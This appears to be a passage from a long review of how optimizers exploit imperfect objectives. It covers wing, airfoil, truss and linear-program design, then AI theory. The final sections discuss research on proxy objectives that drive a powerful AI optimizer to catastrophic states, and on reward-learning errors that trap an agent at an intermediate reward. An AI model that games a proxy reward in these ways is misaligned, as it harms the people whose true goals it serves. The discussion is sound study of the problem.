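The optimizer thinned the outer wing until it reached the 25% limit. It made up the lost volume near the fuselage, where the wing became up to 20% thicker. A thin outer wing has less drag but needs a much heavier structure, and weight was not in the objective. Of the aerodynamic examples here, this one comes closest to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which the optimizer drives an omitted attribute to its lower bound.

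The front edge of the outer wing also became sharp. Air tends to separate from a sharp edge at other angles of attack, but the objective included only one flight condition, so it did not penalize the sharpness.

Lyu and colleagues tested a remedy for each defect. When they required at least the original thickness everywhere, drag was five counts higher than on the thin wing. They thought the lighter structure would probably offset the added drag.

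To address the sharp front edge, Lyu and colleagues optimized the wing for five equally weighted conditions: the original one, lift 10% higher and lower, and Mach number 0.01 higher and lower. Drag at the original condition rose by about two counts, or roughly 1%, but the new wing performed significantly better away from that condition. It had a weak shock at every condition, while the earlier wing had no shock at the original condition. The new wing's front edge was blunter, but they thought improving it further would also require a low-speed condition.

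If engine efficiency and fuel load stay the same, an aircraft's range is proportional to ML/D, the Mach number multiplied by the ratio of lift to drag. The highest ML/D was 13.90 for the original wing, 14.46 for the one-condition wing and 14.47 for the five-condition wing. The five-condition wing also stayed within 1% of its highest value over a wider span of speeds and lifts.

For 720 free variables, the theorem would require 721 conditions. One step on the finest grid took about 770 processor-hours for a single condition, so a step with all 721 would take about 555,000. Five conditions were enough for a useful improvement, so the theorem's number is a poor guide to how many a designer needs.

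### Adding a limit on buffet

All five of those conditions were close to normal cruise. In *Buffet-Onset Constraint Formulation for Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, Kenway and Martins studied buffet, a dangerous shaking that begins outside that region. It occurs when a strong shock makes the air separate from the wing and starts to move back and forth, about ten times a second. Aviation rules require a 30% margin between an airliner's lift in cruise and the lift at which buffet begins. This margin allows the aircraft to turn at a 40-degree bank without shaking.

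Simulating the shaking itself would take too long, because an optimization needs hundreds of evaluations. Engineers often estimate the start of buffet from a plot of lift against angle of attack. They shift the straight part of the curve by 0.1 degrees and find where the actual curve crosses the shifted line. Kenway and Martins decided against using this method as a constraint, partly because an optimizer could move the crossing point by changing the curve at low lift.

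They measured separation directly instead. At each point on the wing, let θ be the angle between the air near the surface and the oncoming air. If cos θ is negative, the air near the surface is flowing backward, which indicates separation. Each point receives the value

χ = 1 / (1 + e^(20(cos θ − 0.1)))

which is close to 1 where the air flows backward and close to 0 where it follows the wing. The formula changes smoothly between the two because the optimizer needs a slope to follow. Kenway and Martins added up χ over the surface and divided by the wing's reference area. A result of 4% best matched the standard estimate of when buffet begins on the original aircraft, and wind-tunnel measurements at two Mach numbers agreed well with it.

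They then optimized the complete Common Research Model, with its body and tail, and did not allow the wing to become thinner anywhere. Some of the optimizations also required separation to stay below 4% at two conditions near the start of buffet. The table shows the change in average ML/D over each aircraft's normal cruise conditions, which span Mach 0.83 to 0.86 and altitudes from the highest that the buffet margin allows to 4,000 feet below it.

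| Cruise conditions in the objective | Treatment of buffet | Change in average ML/D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | −4.6% |
| 1 | Drag near buffet, two conditions weighted 1/3 each | −0.5% |
| 1 | Drag near buffet, two conditions weighted 1/6 each | +1.1% |
| 1 | Limit on separation at two conditions | −0.1% |
| 5 | None | +0.6% |
| 5 | Limit on separation at two conditions | +2.0% |

The aircraft in the first row had the highest peak ML/D, 17.73 compared with 17.13 for the original. But the peak occurred at a lift beyond the buffet margin, so no airline could have used it.

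Optimizing the wing for five cruise conditions made it efficient over a wider range but lowered the lift at which buffet began. The aircraft would have had to fly lower, where it was less efficient, and would have lost most of the gain. Adding more cruise conditions would not have helped, because drag in ordinary cruise is a poor indicator of how soon the air will separate at higher lift.

Conditions near buffet do carry this information, since separation affects drag there. Including them in the objective delayed buffet, but the result depended heavily on their weights. With a weight of one third each, drag at the main cruise condition rose by 2.8 counts. Lower weights worked much better, but Kenway and Martins had picked them arbitrarily and warned that they might not suit another aircraft. The separation limit avoids the need to choose weights because the rules already specify the margin.

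The limit did not help much by itself, as the fourth row shows. The best result in the table came from combining it with five cruise conditions. When Kenway and Martins also let the optimizer choose the cruise lift, the gain rose slightly, to about 2.1%.

The limit is an inexact proxy for buffet. To keep the search stable at the buffet conditions, Kenway and Martins used a flow calculation that slightly underestimated separation. A more accurate calculation afterward showed that buffet began a little too early. Every optimized aircraft was also worse than the original somewhere between Mach 0.86 and 0.88 at low lift, a region where none of the problems included a flight condition.

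### When no single shape suits every condition

The five-condition airliner wing lost only about 1% at its main condition because the conditions were similar. Aircraft that fly both above and below the speed of sound require a harder compromise. In *Multipoint Aerodynamic Shape Optimization for Subsonic and Supersonic Regimes*, Mangano and Martins (2020) optimized an airfoil for a supersonic business jet at Mach 1.45, 0.95 and 0.44. A sharp nose reduces drag at the highest speed but causes flow separation at the lowest.

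| Airfoil | Drag at Mach 1.45 (counts) | Drag at Mach 0.95 (counts) | Drag at Mach 0.44 (counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shape, equal weights | 307.5 | 264.8 | 81.7 |
| Fixed shape, weighted for a Paris–New York flight | 244.2 | 277.6 | 434.9 |
| Movable edges, equal weights | 243.2 | 263.8 | 73.7 |

An airfoil designed only for Mach 1.45 had 240.7 counts of drag at that speed, and the equal-weight compromise had 28% more. The route weights (85% supersonic, 10% transonic and 5% subsonic) removed almost all of that penalty but increased drag at the lowest speed more than fivefold. The equal-weight and route-weight airfoils both came from an objective that included all three speeds, so including a condition does little to prevent poor performance there if its weight is small.

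Mangano and Martins also let the front and rear edges of the airfoil tilt by a different angle at each speed. The penalty at Mach 1.45 then fell to about 1%, and drag at Mach 0.44 fell by nearly 10%. More freedom helped because the airfoil could change shape in flight, unlike Drela's airfoils, whose bumps were fixed. The objective did not include the weight or complexity of the mechanism that would move the edges.

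### Giving the optimizer less freedom

Instead of adding conditions, a designer can reduce the number of shape variables. Lyu and colleagues tested the effect on drag by repeating their one-condition optimization with fewer control points. With 192 instead of 720, drag was only 0.6 counts higher and the search took 40% fewer steps, so nearly three quarters of the variables had contributed almost nothing at the design condition. With 18, drag was 5.4 counts higher. The comparison covers only the design condition, so it does not show whether the simpler wings were better at other flight conditions.

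Poole and colleagues provide evidence on that point. They applied singular value decomposition to a library of existing airfoils to find the few shape changes that best account for the differences among them. Each change alters the whole outline, so a small set of them can't easily form narrow bumps.

With 12 such variables and no friction in the simulation, optimizing the NACA 0012 for Mach 0.75 alone reduced its drag at that speed by 95%. Adding a second condition at Mach 0.73 raised the drag at Mach 0.75 by only about one count. But both optimized airfoils performed poorly when the speed or the load on the wing changed. A broad change of shape is enough to remove a shock, and Morawetz's theorem implies that small disturbances can bring shocks back, even if the airfoil looks smooth.

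Using fewer variables can therefore prevent failures that need fine detail, such as the Daedalus bumps, but not failures that a broad change can cause. The same should be true of limiting the surface's curvature. Using fewer variables also reduces originality. Li and colleagues point out that with a small set of standard shape variables, an optimizer merely selects from shapes that the designer's model already contains.

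### A better objective at a single condition

Poole and colleagues avoided the fragile designs by changing the objective. They asked for the longest range instead of the lowest drag, and let the optimizer choose the Mach number M as well as the shape:

maximize M·C_L / (C_D + κC_L²), with M²C_L held fixed

Holding M²C_L fixed means the wing must carry the same weight at any speed, for a given altitude. The term κC_L² represents induced drag, which a real wing creates when it produces lift. A two-dimensional airfoil has none, so Poole and colleagues had to add it.

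This term made a large difference. When κ was 0, the optimizer chose high lift at about Mach 0.69 and produced shock-free airfoils for all four loads. When κ was 0.1, the objective penalized high lift, so the optimizer chose a speed near Mach 0.79, even though this produced a shock. These airfoils had less drag than the NACA 0012 at every Mach number tested, and their drag began to rise steeply at a higher speed than that of the two-condition airfoil. Each evaluation still needed only one flow calculation.

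The result depends on how slender the wing is. A κ of 0.1 corresponds to a wing whose span is only about three times its average width. For a very slender wing, with a κ of 0.015, the optimizer generally still avoided shocks. The Common Research Model's wing is in between, with a span about eight times its average width, so we can't tell from these tests what would happen for an airliner.

### Current practice

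Researchers still often test optimizers on problems with a single flight condition. *Derivative-free optimization is competitive for aerodynamic design optimization in moderate dimensions* (Plaban, Bachman and Renganathan, 2025) compares methods that need no gradients with gradient-based search using the adjoint method, which it describes as the gold standard. Its three test cases, two airfoils and a wing, each use one Mach number. That is reasonable for comparing search methods, but the design with the lowest drag at one Mach number is not necessarily the best wing.

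Other recent work includes a few more conditions. The Daedalus problem that Fazliani and colleagues reused in 2026 has six, and the 2025 study of the Common Research Model has two. These are research problems, and aircraft manufacturers may well check far more conditions before building.

For simple airfoils, fast neural networks such as NeuralFoil are making computing time a weaker reason to leave conditions out.

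## Designing against uncertainty

Even with a fast computer, a designer using multipoint optimization must still choose a list of conditions and a weight for each. Robust optimization starts from a description of what might vary, such as the speed, the load or the manufactured shape, and by how much. The optimizer then looks for the design with the best average or worst-case performance over that range.

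### Three formulas for a robust design

Let f(x, u) be the cost of a design x, such as its drag, when the uncertain quantity has the value u. If p(u) describes how likely each value is, the designer can ask for the best average, or expected value:

minimize E[f(x, u)] = ∫ f(x, u) p(u) du

A designer who also wants steady performance can add a penalty for variance, with k setting the size of the penalty:

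minimize E[f(x, u)] + k · Var[f(x, u)]

The third formula needs no probabilities. It needs an uncertainty set U, which contains every value of u that the design must withstand:

minimize the largest value of f(x, u) for u in U

Suppose an aircraft flies at its usual speed 90% of the time and at a higher speed the other 10%, and the designer can choose among three airfoils. The table gives each airfoil's drag in counts, with k equal to 0.05.

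| Airfoil | Usual speed | Higher speed | Mean | Mean plus variance penalty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 160 | 106 | 122.2 | 160 |
| B | 110 | 130 | 112 | 113.8 | 130 |
| C | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

A is best under the expected-value formula, B under the mean-variance formula, and C under the worst-case formula. The first two results depend on the probabilities. If the aircraft spent more than 25% of its time at the higher speed, B would have a lower mean than A. The worst-case result depends only on which speeds are in the set, and without the higher speed it would be A.

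A variance penalty counts good surprises as well as bad ones. With k equal to 0.5, the mean-variance formula also chooses C. Suppose a designer then reduces C's drag at the usual speed from 120 to 90 without changing it at the higher speed. The score would worsen from 120 to 133.5, so the optimizer would reject an airfoil that is never worse than C and usually much better. Li and colleagues note that methods for reducing variability are most practical when the designer can adjust the average at almost no cost.

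Worst-case design can cover constraints as well as the objective. In the general form given in *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002), a design must satisfy every constraint for every value in the uncertainty set.

### Airfoils for a range of speeds

An optimizer can't calculate drag at every Mach number, so it estimates the average from a few. According to Li and colleagues, Huyse and Lewis traced the dips in multipoint drag curves to this estimate. The optimizer lowers drag at the sampled speeds, so the estimate falls more than the true average. Huyse and Lewis suggested changing the sampled speeds at every step, so the optimizer has no fixed set of speeds to exploit. This method, which shifts the Mach numbers randomly, did slightly better than fixed Mach numbers on the NACA 0012.

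Optimizing for the worst case does not avoid the problem if the optimizer still checks only a few speeds. Li and colleagues proved that any solution of the multipoint problem also solves a suitably weighted worst-case problem at the same speeds. An airfoil optimized for the worst case can therefore have the same dips.

In *Options for Robust Airfoil Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Padula and Li tested 12 versions of the expected-value approach at NASA Langley. They assumed every Mach number from 0.70 to 0.80 was equally likely, started from the NACA 0012 airfoil, and gave the optimizer 20 shape variables. Most versions sampled four Mach numbers. Some required drag to fall at each of them in every step, as in profile optimization, while others let drag rise at one speed if the average fell.

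All 12 versions produced smooth airfoils with less drag across the range. Fixed and random Mach numbers gave nearly the same results. A version with 21 Mach numbers, the number required by the theorem of Li and colleagues, gave almost the same drag curve as one with four, but each step took about five times as much computation. The versions that required equal progress at every speed produced different shapes from the rest, and Padula and Li concluded that the problem has many good answers.

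Like the tests by Li and colleagues, these tests left out friction and started from an airfoil that the optimizer could improve at every speed, so they provide little evidence of how much robustness reduces performance.

Not all speeds are equally likely in practice. Huyse (2001), in *Free-form Airfoil Shape Optimization Under Uncertainty*, considered several distributions over the same range of Mach numbers, including ones that favored the low end, the high end and the middle. According to Huyse, a key advantage of this approach over multipoint design is that the optimizer automatically accounts for how likely each condition is. The designer has to justify a distribution, possibly with flight records, instead of a list of arbitrary weights.

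In *Comparing optimization under uncertainty and multi-point optimization for airfoil shape design*, Bank (Purdue University) tested the two approaches on a low-speed airfoil with an uncertain flight speed. The airfoil designed under uncertainty was no better at the multipoint design's specified speeds, but it had at least 32% less drag at other speeds. Modeling flight speed with a beta distribution, which can make some speeds more likely than others, led to lower drag at the specified speeds than using a uniform distribution.

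A 32% gain over a multipoint design is large, and suggests that the multipoint airfoil was closely tuned to its chosen speeds. Designing it for more speeds might have closed much of the gap. Lyu and colleagues' five-condition wing performed about 1% worse at the design point, which is a better guide to how much performance is lost there by designing for robustness.

### Searching for the worst imperfection

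For structures, the uncertain quantity is often the shape. Optimized structures can be sensitive to small errors in shape because their buckling modes coincide, and some patterns of error do far more harm than others. Designing for the worst case therefore means solving one optimization problem inside another. In the inner problem, the designer searches for the most damaging imperfection within stated bounds, and in the outer problem, for the structure that best withstands it.

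*Worst Imperfection for Stable Bifurcation* carries out the inner search, which it calls anti-optimization, for a slender upright truss. The search could move the joints, within a limit on the total movement, and change the loads on them by up to 1%. It found an imperfection that reduced the buckling load to 68% of the perfect truss's. When springs supported the top of the truss from the side, the worst imperfection reduced the buckling load to 81%.

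An engineer without such a search might try an imperfection shaped like one of the truss's own buckling modes. With the lowest symmetrical mode and the same total movement, the truss kept 88% of its buckling load without springs and 91% with them. In both cases, the loss was less than half the largest possible loss. The worst shape also changed when the springs were added, so an engineer can't find it once and reuse it. The permitted errors were large, though. In the truss without springs, the worst shape moved two joints by 138 millimeters in a structure one meter wide, and a competent builder would make much smaller errors.

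The inner search for the worst imperfection is easier when the buckling modes coincide exactly. Triantafyllidis and Peek showed in *On Stability and the Worst Imperfection Shape in Solids* that the worst imperfection then follows the direction in which the perfect structure loses load fastest after buckling, so an engineer can find it by studying the perfect structure. They also point out that the more design parameters an optimizer has, the more modes it brings together.

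De Faria's *Prebuckling enhancement of beams and plates under uncertain loadings* describes an optimization problem that involves both searches. The optimizer could vary the thickness of a 1 by 1.5 meter plate at 15 places without changing its mass. The aim was to keep the plate as flat as possible under any mixture of lengthwise compression, sideways compression and shear, whatever mixture of certain wavy imperfections it started with.

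There are infinitely many such mixtures, but de Faria proved that the worst case is always a single imperfection under a single kind of load, so the computer had to check only a short list of these cases for each design. The optimized plate bent far less than a uniform plate of the same mass, and its buckling load was slightly higher.

Its thickness, however, ranged from 0.44 to 13.9 millimeters, while the uniform plate was 5 millimeters thick throughout. De Faria pointed out that these changes in thickness concentrate stress, which could cause fatigue cracks. The problem did not include stress, so protecting the plate against imperfections and loads did not stop the optimizer from making it dangerously thin in places. De Faria suggested limiting the stress directly or setting a minimum thickness for the whole plate.

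Another approach treats imperfections as random. *Optimization of Imperfection-Sensitive Structures* (1989) does this for a column on an elastic foundation and aims for a required reliability. The imperfections significantly changed the best design.

### Trusses that give way under a small load

In *Robust Truss Topology Design via Semidefinite Programming*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1997) studied trusses under uncertain loads. Their optimizer divided a fixed amount of material among possible bars to make a truss as stiff as possible. They measured stiffness by compliance, which is the force on each joint multiplied by the distance the joint moves, summed over all joints. Lower compliance means a stiffer truss.

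Their simplest truss had six joints and one stated load. The best design for that load had a compliance of 16, but one of its bars was free to swing around its end, so any sideways force, however small, would have moved it. The stated load pulled straight along the bar, so bracing it would not have lowered the compliance.

The robust version also had to resist forces about a tenth as large as the stated load, in any direction, at every free joint. The optimizer added three thin bars containing 3.5% of the material. Compliance rose by only 0.9% under the stated load, to 16.148, and was 17.4 under the worst load in the set.

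A larger example was a bracket fixed to a wall, with 2,040 possible bars and one downward force at its free end. In the truss optimized for that force, a force only 0.5% as large at another joint produced more than 8.4 times the compliance. The small force would move that joint at least 1,680 times as far as the full force moved the end of the bracket. No real truss could move that far, so in practice this one would collapse.

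Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then kept the 12 joints that the first truss used and optimized again, this time including forces of up to 10% of the main one at each free joint. The new truss was only 0.24% less stiff under the main force. Its compliance under any of the loads considered was at most 3% above that of the first truss under the main force alone.

They chose carefully where to allow the small forces. A force on an empty joint of the grid would make the optimizer run bars to it, even if the structure didn't otherwise need that joint. The uncertainty set can therefore change what gets built, as well as how strong it is.

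Robustness sometimes required a greater loss of stiffness. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also designed towers with three, four or five sides to resist twisting forces at the top. The forces acted on all the top joints together in one set of problems and on one joint at a time in the other. The table gives compliance relative to that of the ordinary truss under its stated loads. The robust trusses allowed for unplanned forces of up to 30% of the stated ones.

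| Tower and twisting forces | Ordinary truss, worst load in the set | Robust truss, stated loads | Robust truss, worst load in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sides, together | 67.8 | 1.003 | 1.003 |
| 4 sides, together | 109.9 | 1.003 | 1.003 |
| 5 sides, together | 24.6 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| 3 sides, separately | 1.27 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 4 sides, separately | 37.7 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 5 sides, separately | 1.69 | 1.56 | 1.56 |

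When the forces acted together, the ordinary trusses had almost no material in the horizontal bars at the top, and thickening those bars fixed the problem with a penalty of 0.3% or less. In the last row, the robust tower's worst case was only 8% better than the ordinary tower's, while its compliance under the stated loads was 56% higher. The ordinary tower already had much of the bracing it needed because it had to resist five separate forces.

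Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found it hard to say which design was better in such cases. As a compromise, they proposed finding the lowest possible worst-case compliance, allowing perhaps 10% more, and then making the truss as stiff as possible under the stated loads.

### Calculations with slightly wrong numbers

An optimizer's solution can also depend on numbers in the problem being exactly right. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000), Ben-Tal and Nemirovski tested this on 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a standard collection. In a linear program, the objective is a weighted sum of the variables, and the constraints set limits on other weighted sums. Businesses and engineers use these programs to plan production and much else.

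One of the 90, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski drew attention to a constraint with coefficients such as 8.598819, which probably describe some technical process. Nobody is likely to know such a quantity to more than three or four digits. Yet if the coefficients are off by 0.01%, the optimal solution can miss the constraint's required value of about 23 by as much as 450% of that value.

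A small error can do this when a constraint depends on the difference between large numbers. For example, 500,000 minus 499,977 is 23, but changing the large numbers by 0.01% in opposite directions changes the difference by about 100. The optimization doesn't penalize such solutions, and meeting a constraint with no margin improves the objective.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski randomly changed the uncertain coefficients in all 90 programs by up to 0.01%. In 13 of them, the usual solution then violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of its required value. The other 77 did not fail this badly, so an optimal solution is often safe enough, but you can't tell from its score whether it is. Protecting the solutions against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%.

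Their antenna example was more extreme. The optimizer chooses how strongly to amplify the signal from each of the antenna's 40 rings. The antenna should respond at a level between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions and as little as possible in the others. The table gives the largest unwanted response, with ranges from 100 trials in which each amplification was slightly wrong.

| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
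|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, ellipsoidal set | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |
| Robust, box set | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |

The ordinary antenna is the best on paper and useless in practice. The robust antennas differ because of the uncertainty set behind each. Take a constraint a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b, in which each x may be wrong by a fraction ε. The box set allows every error to be as harmful as possible at once, which requires a safety margin of

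ε · (|a₁x₁| + … + |aₙxₙ|)

The ellipsoidal set assumes that independent errors will partly cancel, and requires a margin of

Ω · ε · √(a₁²x₁² + … + aₙ²xₙ²)

where the designer chooses Ω. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation ε, an Ω of 5.24 keeps the chance of violating the constraint below one in a million. With 100 terms of size 1, the box requires a margin of 100ε and the ellipsoid 52.4ε. The smaller margin leaves more room for performance, but Ben-Tal and Nemirovski advise using it only with strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and that very large ones are rare.

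### What the uncertainty set leaves out

A worst-case design's guarantee holds only "within a prescribed uncertainty set", as Ben-Tal and Nemirovski put it in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*. They list choosing a reasonable set among the method's main challenges.

A robust design can tolerate errors somewhat larger than those it was designed for. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed both robust antennas for errors of 0.1%, and both coped with errors of the same kind that were 20 times as large. But a robust design may still fail in ways the problem leaves out. The robust bracket can resist a small force at any of its joints, but its designers measured only compliance, and nothing in the problem kept a long thin bar from buckling. The same omission weakened Ferrari and Sigmund's stiffness-only column. De Faria's plate was safe against every listed imperfection and load but prone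 to fatigue.

A designer can't solve this by putting everything imaginable into the set. The antenna designed for the more pessimistic set had 1.7 times the unwanted response of the other antenna, and the five-sided tower gave up much of its stiffness for a little protection. In aerodynamics, Schillings warns that worst-case formulations can lead to overly conservative designs, and focuses on alternatives such as chance constraints, which allow a design to violate a requirement with some small probability. Calculating that probability also requires a model of what might happen.

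### Highly optimized tolerance

Jean Carlson, a physicist, and John Doyle, an engineer, argued in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999) that systems tuned by design or evolution to withstand expected disturbances become extremely sensitive to design flaws and to unexpected disturbances.

One of their models is a forest on a grid. Sparks land more often in some places than in others, and a spark that hits a tree burns it and every tree connected to it. The designer leaves some squares empty as firebreaks, to save as many trees as possible on average. The best forests are dense, with many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. Most fires are small, but a rare spark in a thinly protected area causes a huge one. Fire sizes follow a power law, in which very large events are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

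A simpler forest with two regions shows the trade-off. Suppose that 90% of fires start in the north and 10% in the south, and that a fire burns an area of 1/r, where r is its region's share of the firebreaks. The last column shows what happens if the designer mistakenly swaps the two probabilities.

| What the designer minimizes | Share of firebreaks in the north | Area burned by a northern fire | Area burned by a southern fire | Average area, as expected | Average area, probabilities reversed |
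|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Average area | 75% | 1.33 | 4.00 | 1.60 | 3.73 |
| Average of the squared area | 68% | 1.48 | 3.08 | 1.64 | 2.92 |

Minimizing the average area reduces the expected damage by 20% compared with an equal split, but nearly doubles it if the fires start mostly in the south. Carlson and Doyle described this fragility.

Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer pointed out in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (2002) that Carlson and Doyle's designer cares only about the average. When they made the designer somewhat averse to large losses, disastrous fires became far less likely. The last row illustrates the effect of such aversion in the two-region forest, where squaring the area shrinks the larger fire by 23% and raises the expected damage by less than 3%. The fragility therefore comes partly from the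 choice of objective and not from optimization as such.

The trade-off also depends on how much the protections compete for the same resources. Building firebreaks in the north leaves less effort for the south, but Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's bracket gained protection against small forces in every direction while losing 0.24% of its stiffness. A power law in real fires or power cuts doesn't show that optimization made a system fragile, because other processes also produce power laws. One is self-organized criticality, in which a system drifts to the edge of instability without any designer. Carlson and Doyle proposed their theory as an alternative to it.

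Risk aversion helps only with dangers the designer has listed. Suppose the forest has a third region, in the west, where the designer believes fires never start. Firebreaks there would take effort without improving any of the three scores, so the optimizer builds none, and the first fire in the west burns the whole region.

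## How much harm an imperfect AI objective can allow in theory

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems cover proxies that leave out an attribute. A careful AI developer might hope to write an objective that includes everything people value and is wrong only in a few places. Several recent papers work out how much harm such an objective could still allow.

### One wrongly rated state

Cross and colleagues imagine researchers who train an agent until its objective passes some test of similarity to true utility, then let it optimize the world. They define an optimizer by its effect on the probabilities of different states of the world. With no optimizing power, it leaves them unchanged. As its power grows, the expected proxy score never falls, and in the limit almost all the probability lies on states that score close to the maximum. One such optimizer gives state x the probability

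P(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(k·g(x))

where p(x) is the starting probability, g(x) is the proxy score, k is the optimizing power, and ∝ means "in proportion to".

A proxy is called catastrophic if every such optimizer, from every starting point, brings expected true utility to its lowest possible value in the limit. It is η-catastrophic if expected utility always ends at or below a level η. This definition is demanding because a proxy that leads only some optimizers to disaster doesn't count.

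The paper's simplest world has finitely many states, each rated from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best). The test guarantees that the proxy is wrong about at most a fraction β of the states. In the paper's example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| Switch setting | True utility | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
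| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy rates three of the four settings correctly, but a powerful optimizer will choose the one that causes a crash. Cross and colleagues prove that a single error is always enough to allow a catastrophe if people rate no state as perfect and don't rate all states the same. Even for a junction with 20 switches, which has 1,048,576 settings, a test that excludes every catastrophic proxy would have to allow no errors.

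Perfect states, which people rate at 1, give some protection. A catastrophic proxy has to underrate all of them and overrate a terrible state, because otherwise an optimizer might select a perfect one. If 99 of 1,000 states are perfect, for example, the proxy must be wrong about at least 100.

These results describe the limit of unlimited power, and much can happen before that. Suppose a world has 1,000 equally likely states. The proxy is right about 999 of them, whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, but it gives a score of 1 to a state that is really worth 0. The formula above then gives these results:

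| Optimizing power k | Chance of the wrongly rated state | Expected proxy score | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 35% | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 87% | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Moderate optimization helps because it mostly moves probability toward states that are good, but stronger optimization moves it to the one state that the proxy overrates. A designer who watched only the proxy score would see improvement throughout.

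### Thin spikes in a continuous world

Real quantities such as positions and temperatures vary continuously, so Cross and colleagues also consider a world described by n numbers between 0 and 1. True utility and the proxy are both continuous and range from 0 to 1. The test now allows small errors everywhere. The proxy passes if, for a state sampled from some probability density, it differs from true utility by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β.

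However small α and β are, a catastrophic proxy can pass. The proof builds one.

1. Start with true utility, but raise the lowest values and reduce the highest ones slightly, by no more than half of α. This leaves room at the top of the scale.
2. Find a state b where true utility is 0. Add a narrow spike there that rises to a proxy score of 1.
3. Add a second spike elsewhere that falls to 0, so that the proxy still covers the full scale.
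4. Make both spikes narrow enough that a sampled state lands in one of them with probability less than β.

The proxy now has a unique maximum at b, one of the worst states, and an optimizer with enough power ends up there.

"Narrow" here means that the spike contains little probability, but its radius need not be small. If all states are equally likely, a ball of radius 0.3 contains 60% of the probability in a one-dimensional world but only about 0.0015% in a ten-dimensional one. So in a world with many dimensions, a proxy can be wrong over a wide region that random sampling almost never reaches.

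### The right attributes with the wrong trade-offs

A proxy can also include every attribute and reward more of each, but trade them off at the wrong rates. In another example from Cross and colleagues, an agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. Better ingredients cost more, so raising satisfaction means serving fewer meals.

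Let m measure a restaurant's meals and s satisfaction, with neither below zero and m² + s² ≤ 100, and let true utility be m + s. True utility peaks at 14.1, when m and s are both about 7.07. Suppose the proxy is m + s²/40, which rises whenever meals or satisfaction rise. The proxy is 8.3 at that point, but it reaches its maximum of 10 when m = 10 and s = 0, where true utility is also 10. Maximizing a proxy that ignored satisfaction would give the same result.

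Any proxy of this kind at least pushes the agent to the trade-off frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that, in a bounded world, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. In the restaurant, the worst frontier points are worth 10, so an agent that fully maximizes such a proxy can't do worse than 10 and won't close the restaurant, which would be worth 0. The agent can reach the worst state only if that state is on the frontier, which requires an oddly shaped set of feasible states.

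Including every attribute therefore limits the damage, but the limit depends on the frontier. Wrong exchange rates are a minor problem if the frontier contains only tolerable compromises, but they could be a very serious one if it extends to a world with enormous wealth and no freedom.

### From possible to likely

These proofs all show that bad proxies exist and can pass a test. Cross and colleagues stress that they have not shown that such proxies "are likely to come about". They describe their own spiked proxy as not particularly natural, and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people.

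Calculating the likelihood requires knowing how often training produces each possible proxy. Cross and colleagues consider the assumption that training favors simple functions, which some evidence supports. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and a suitable choice of language can make almost any function likely or unlikely. We would need to know much more about training before we could use this assumption to calculate the likelihood.

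Harmful errors may be more common than the spike construction suggests. A proxy that overrates any bad state enough will draw a powerful optimizer to it, even if that state isn't the worst one. The airfoil searches of Fazliani and colleagues moved toward shapes whose performance the neural network badly overrated, although no one had planted an error in the network.

Some training methods also tend to produce AIs that mistake a means for an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, consider an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them only to stay healthy. An assistant that can't tell which is true may treat eating vegetables as her end when it is only a means to health.

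Their example has three states: a common state worth 0, an unpleasant intermediate step worth −1, and a goal worth a large reward M. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state and usually stays there a long time. If M is 20 and leaving the common state takes 100 moves on average, a full cycle takes an average of 102 moves and earns 19, or about 0.19 per move.

Suppose the proxy gives the intermediate step a reward of 1, because people approve of progress toward the goal. The full cycle earns 21 proxy points, or about 0.21 per move, but waiting at the intermediate step earns 1 per move, so the agent stays there and never reaches the goal. Its true average is −1, the lowest any policy can get.

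A common way of learning rewards can cause this error. Developers show people pairs of short clips of behavior, ask which they prefer, and assume that each choice depends only on the rewards within the clips. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, the learned reward includes the future value they expect. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data from single-step clips, the learned reward contains only this expected future value, and the agent in their example gets stuck. Longer clips produce a mixture of the two, though Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their exact definition of mixing is probably too restrictive for real systems. The example doesn't give a failure rate, but it shows a harmful proxy arising from an ordinary method, without an adversary choosing where to put a spike.

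### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe. They study objectives that score only outcomes, such as whether a disease has been cured. Other objectives score the agent's actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people. Outcome-based objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure without knowing how to find one, but they leave the agent free to choose any method.

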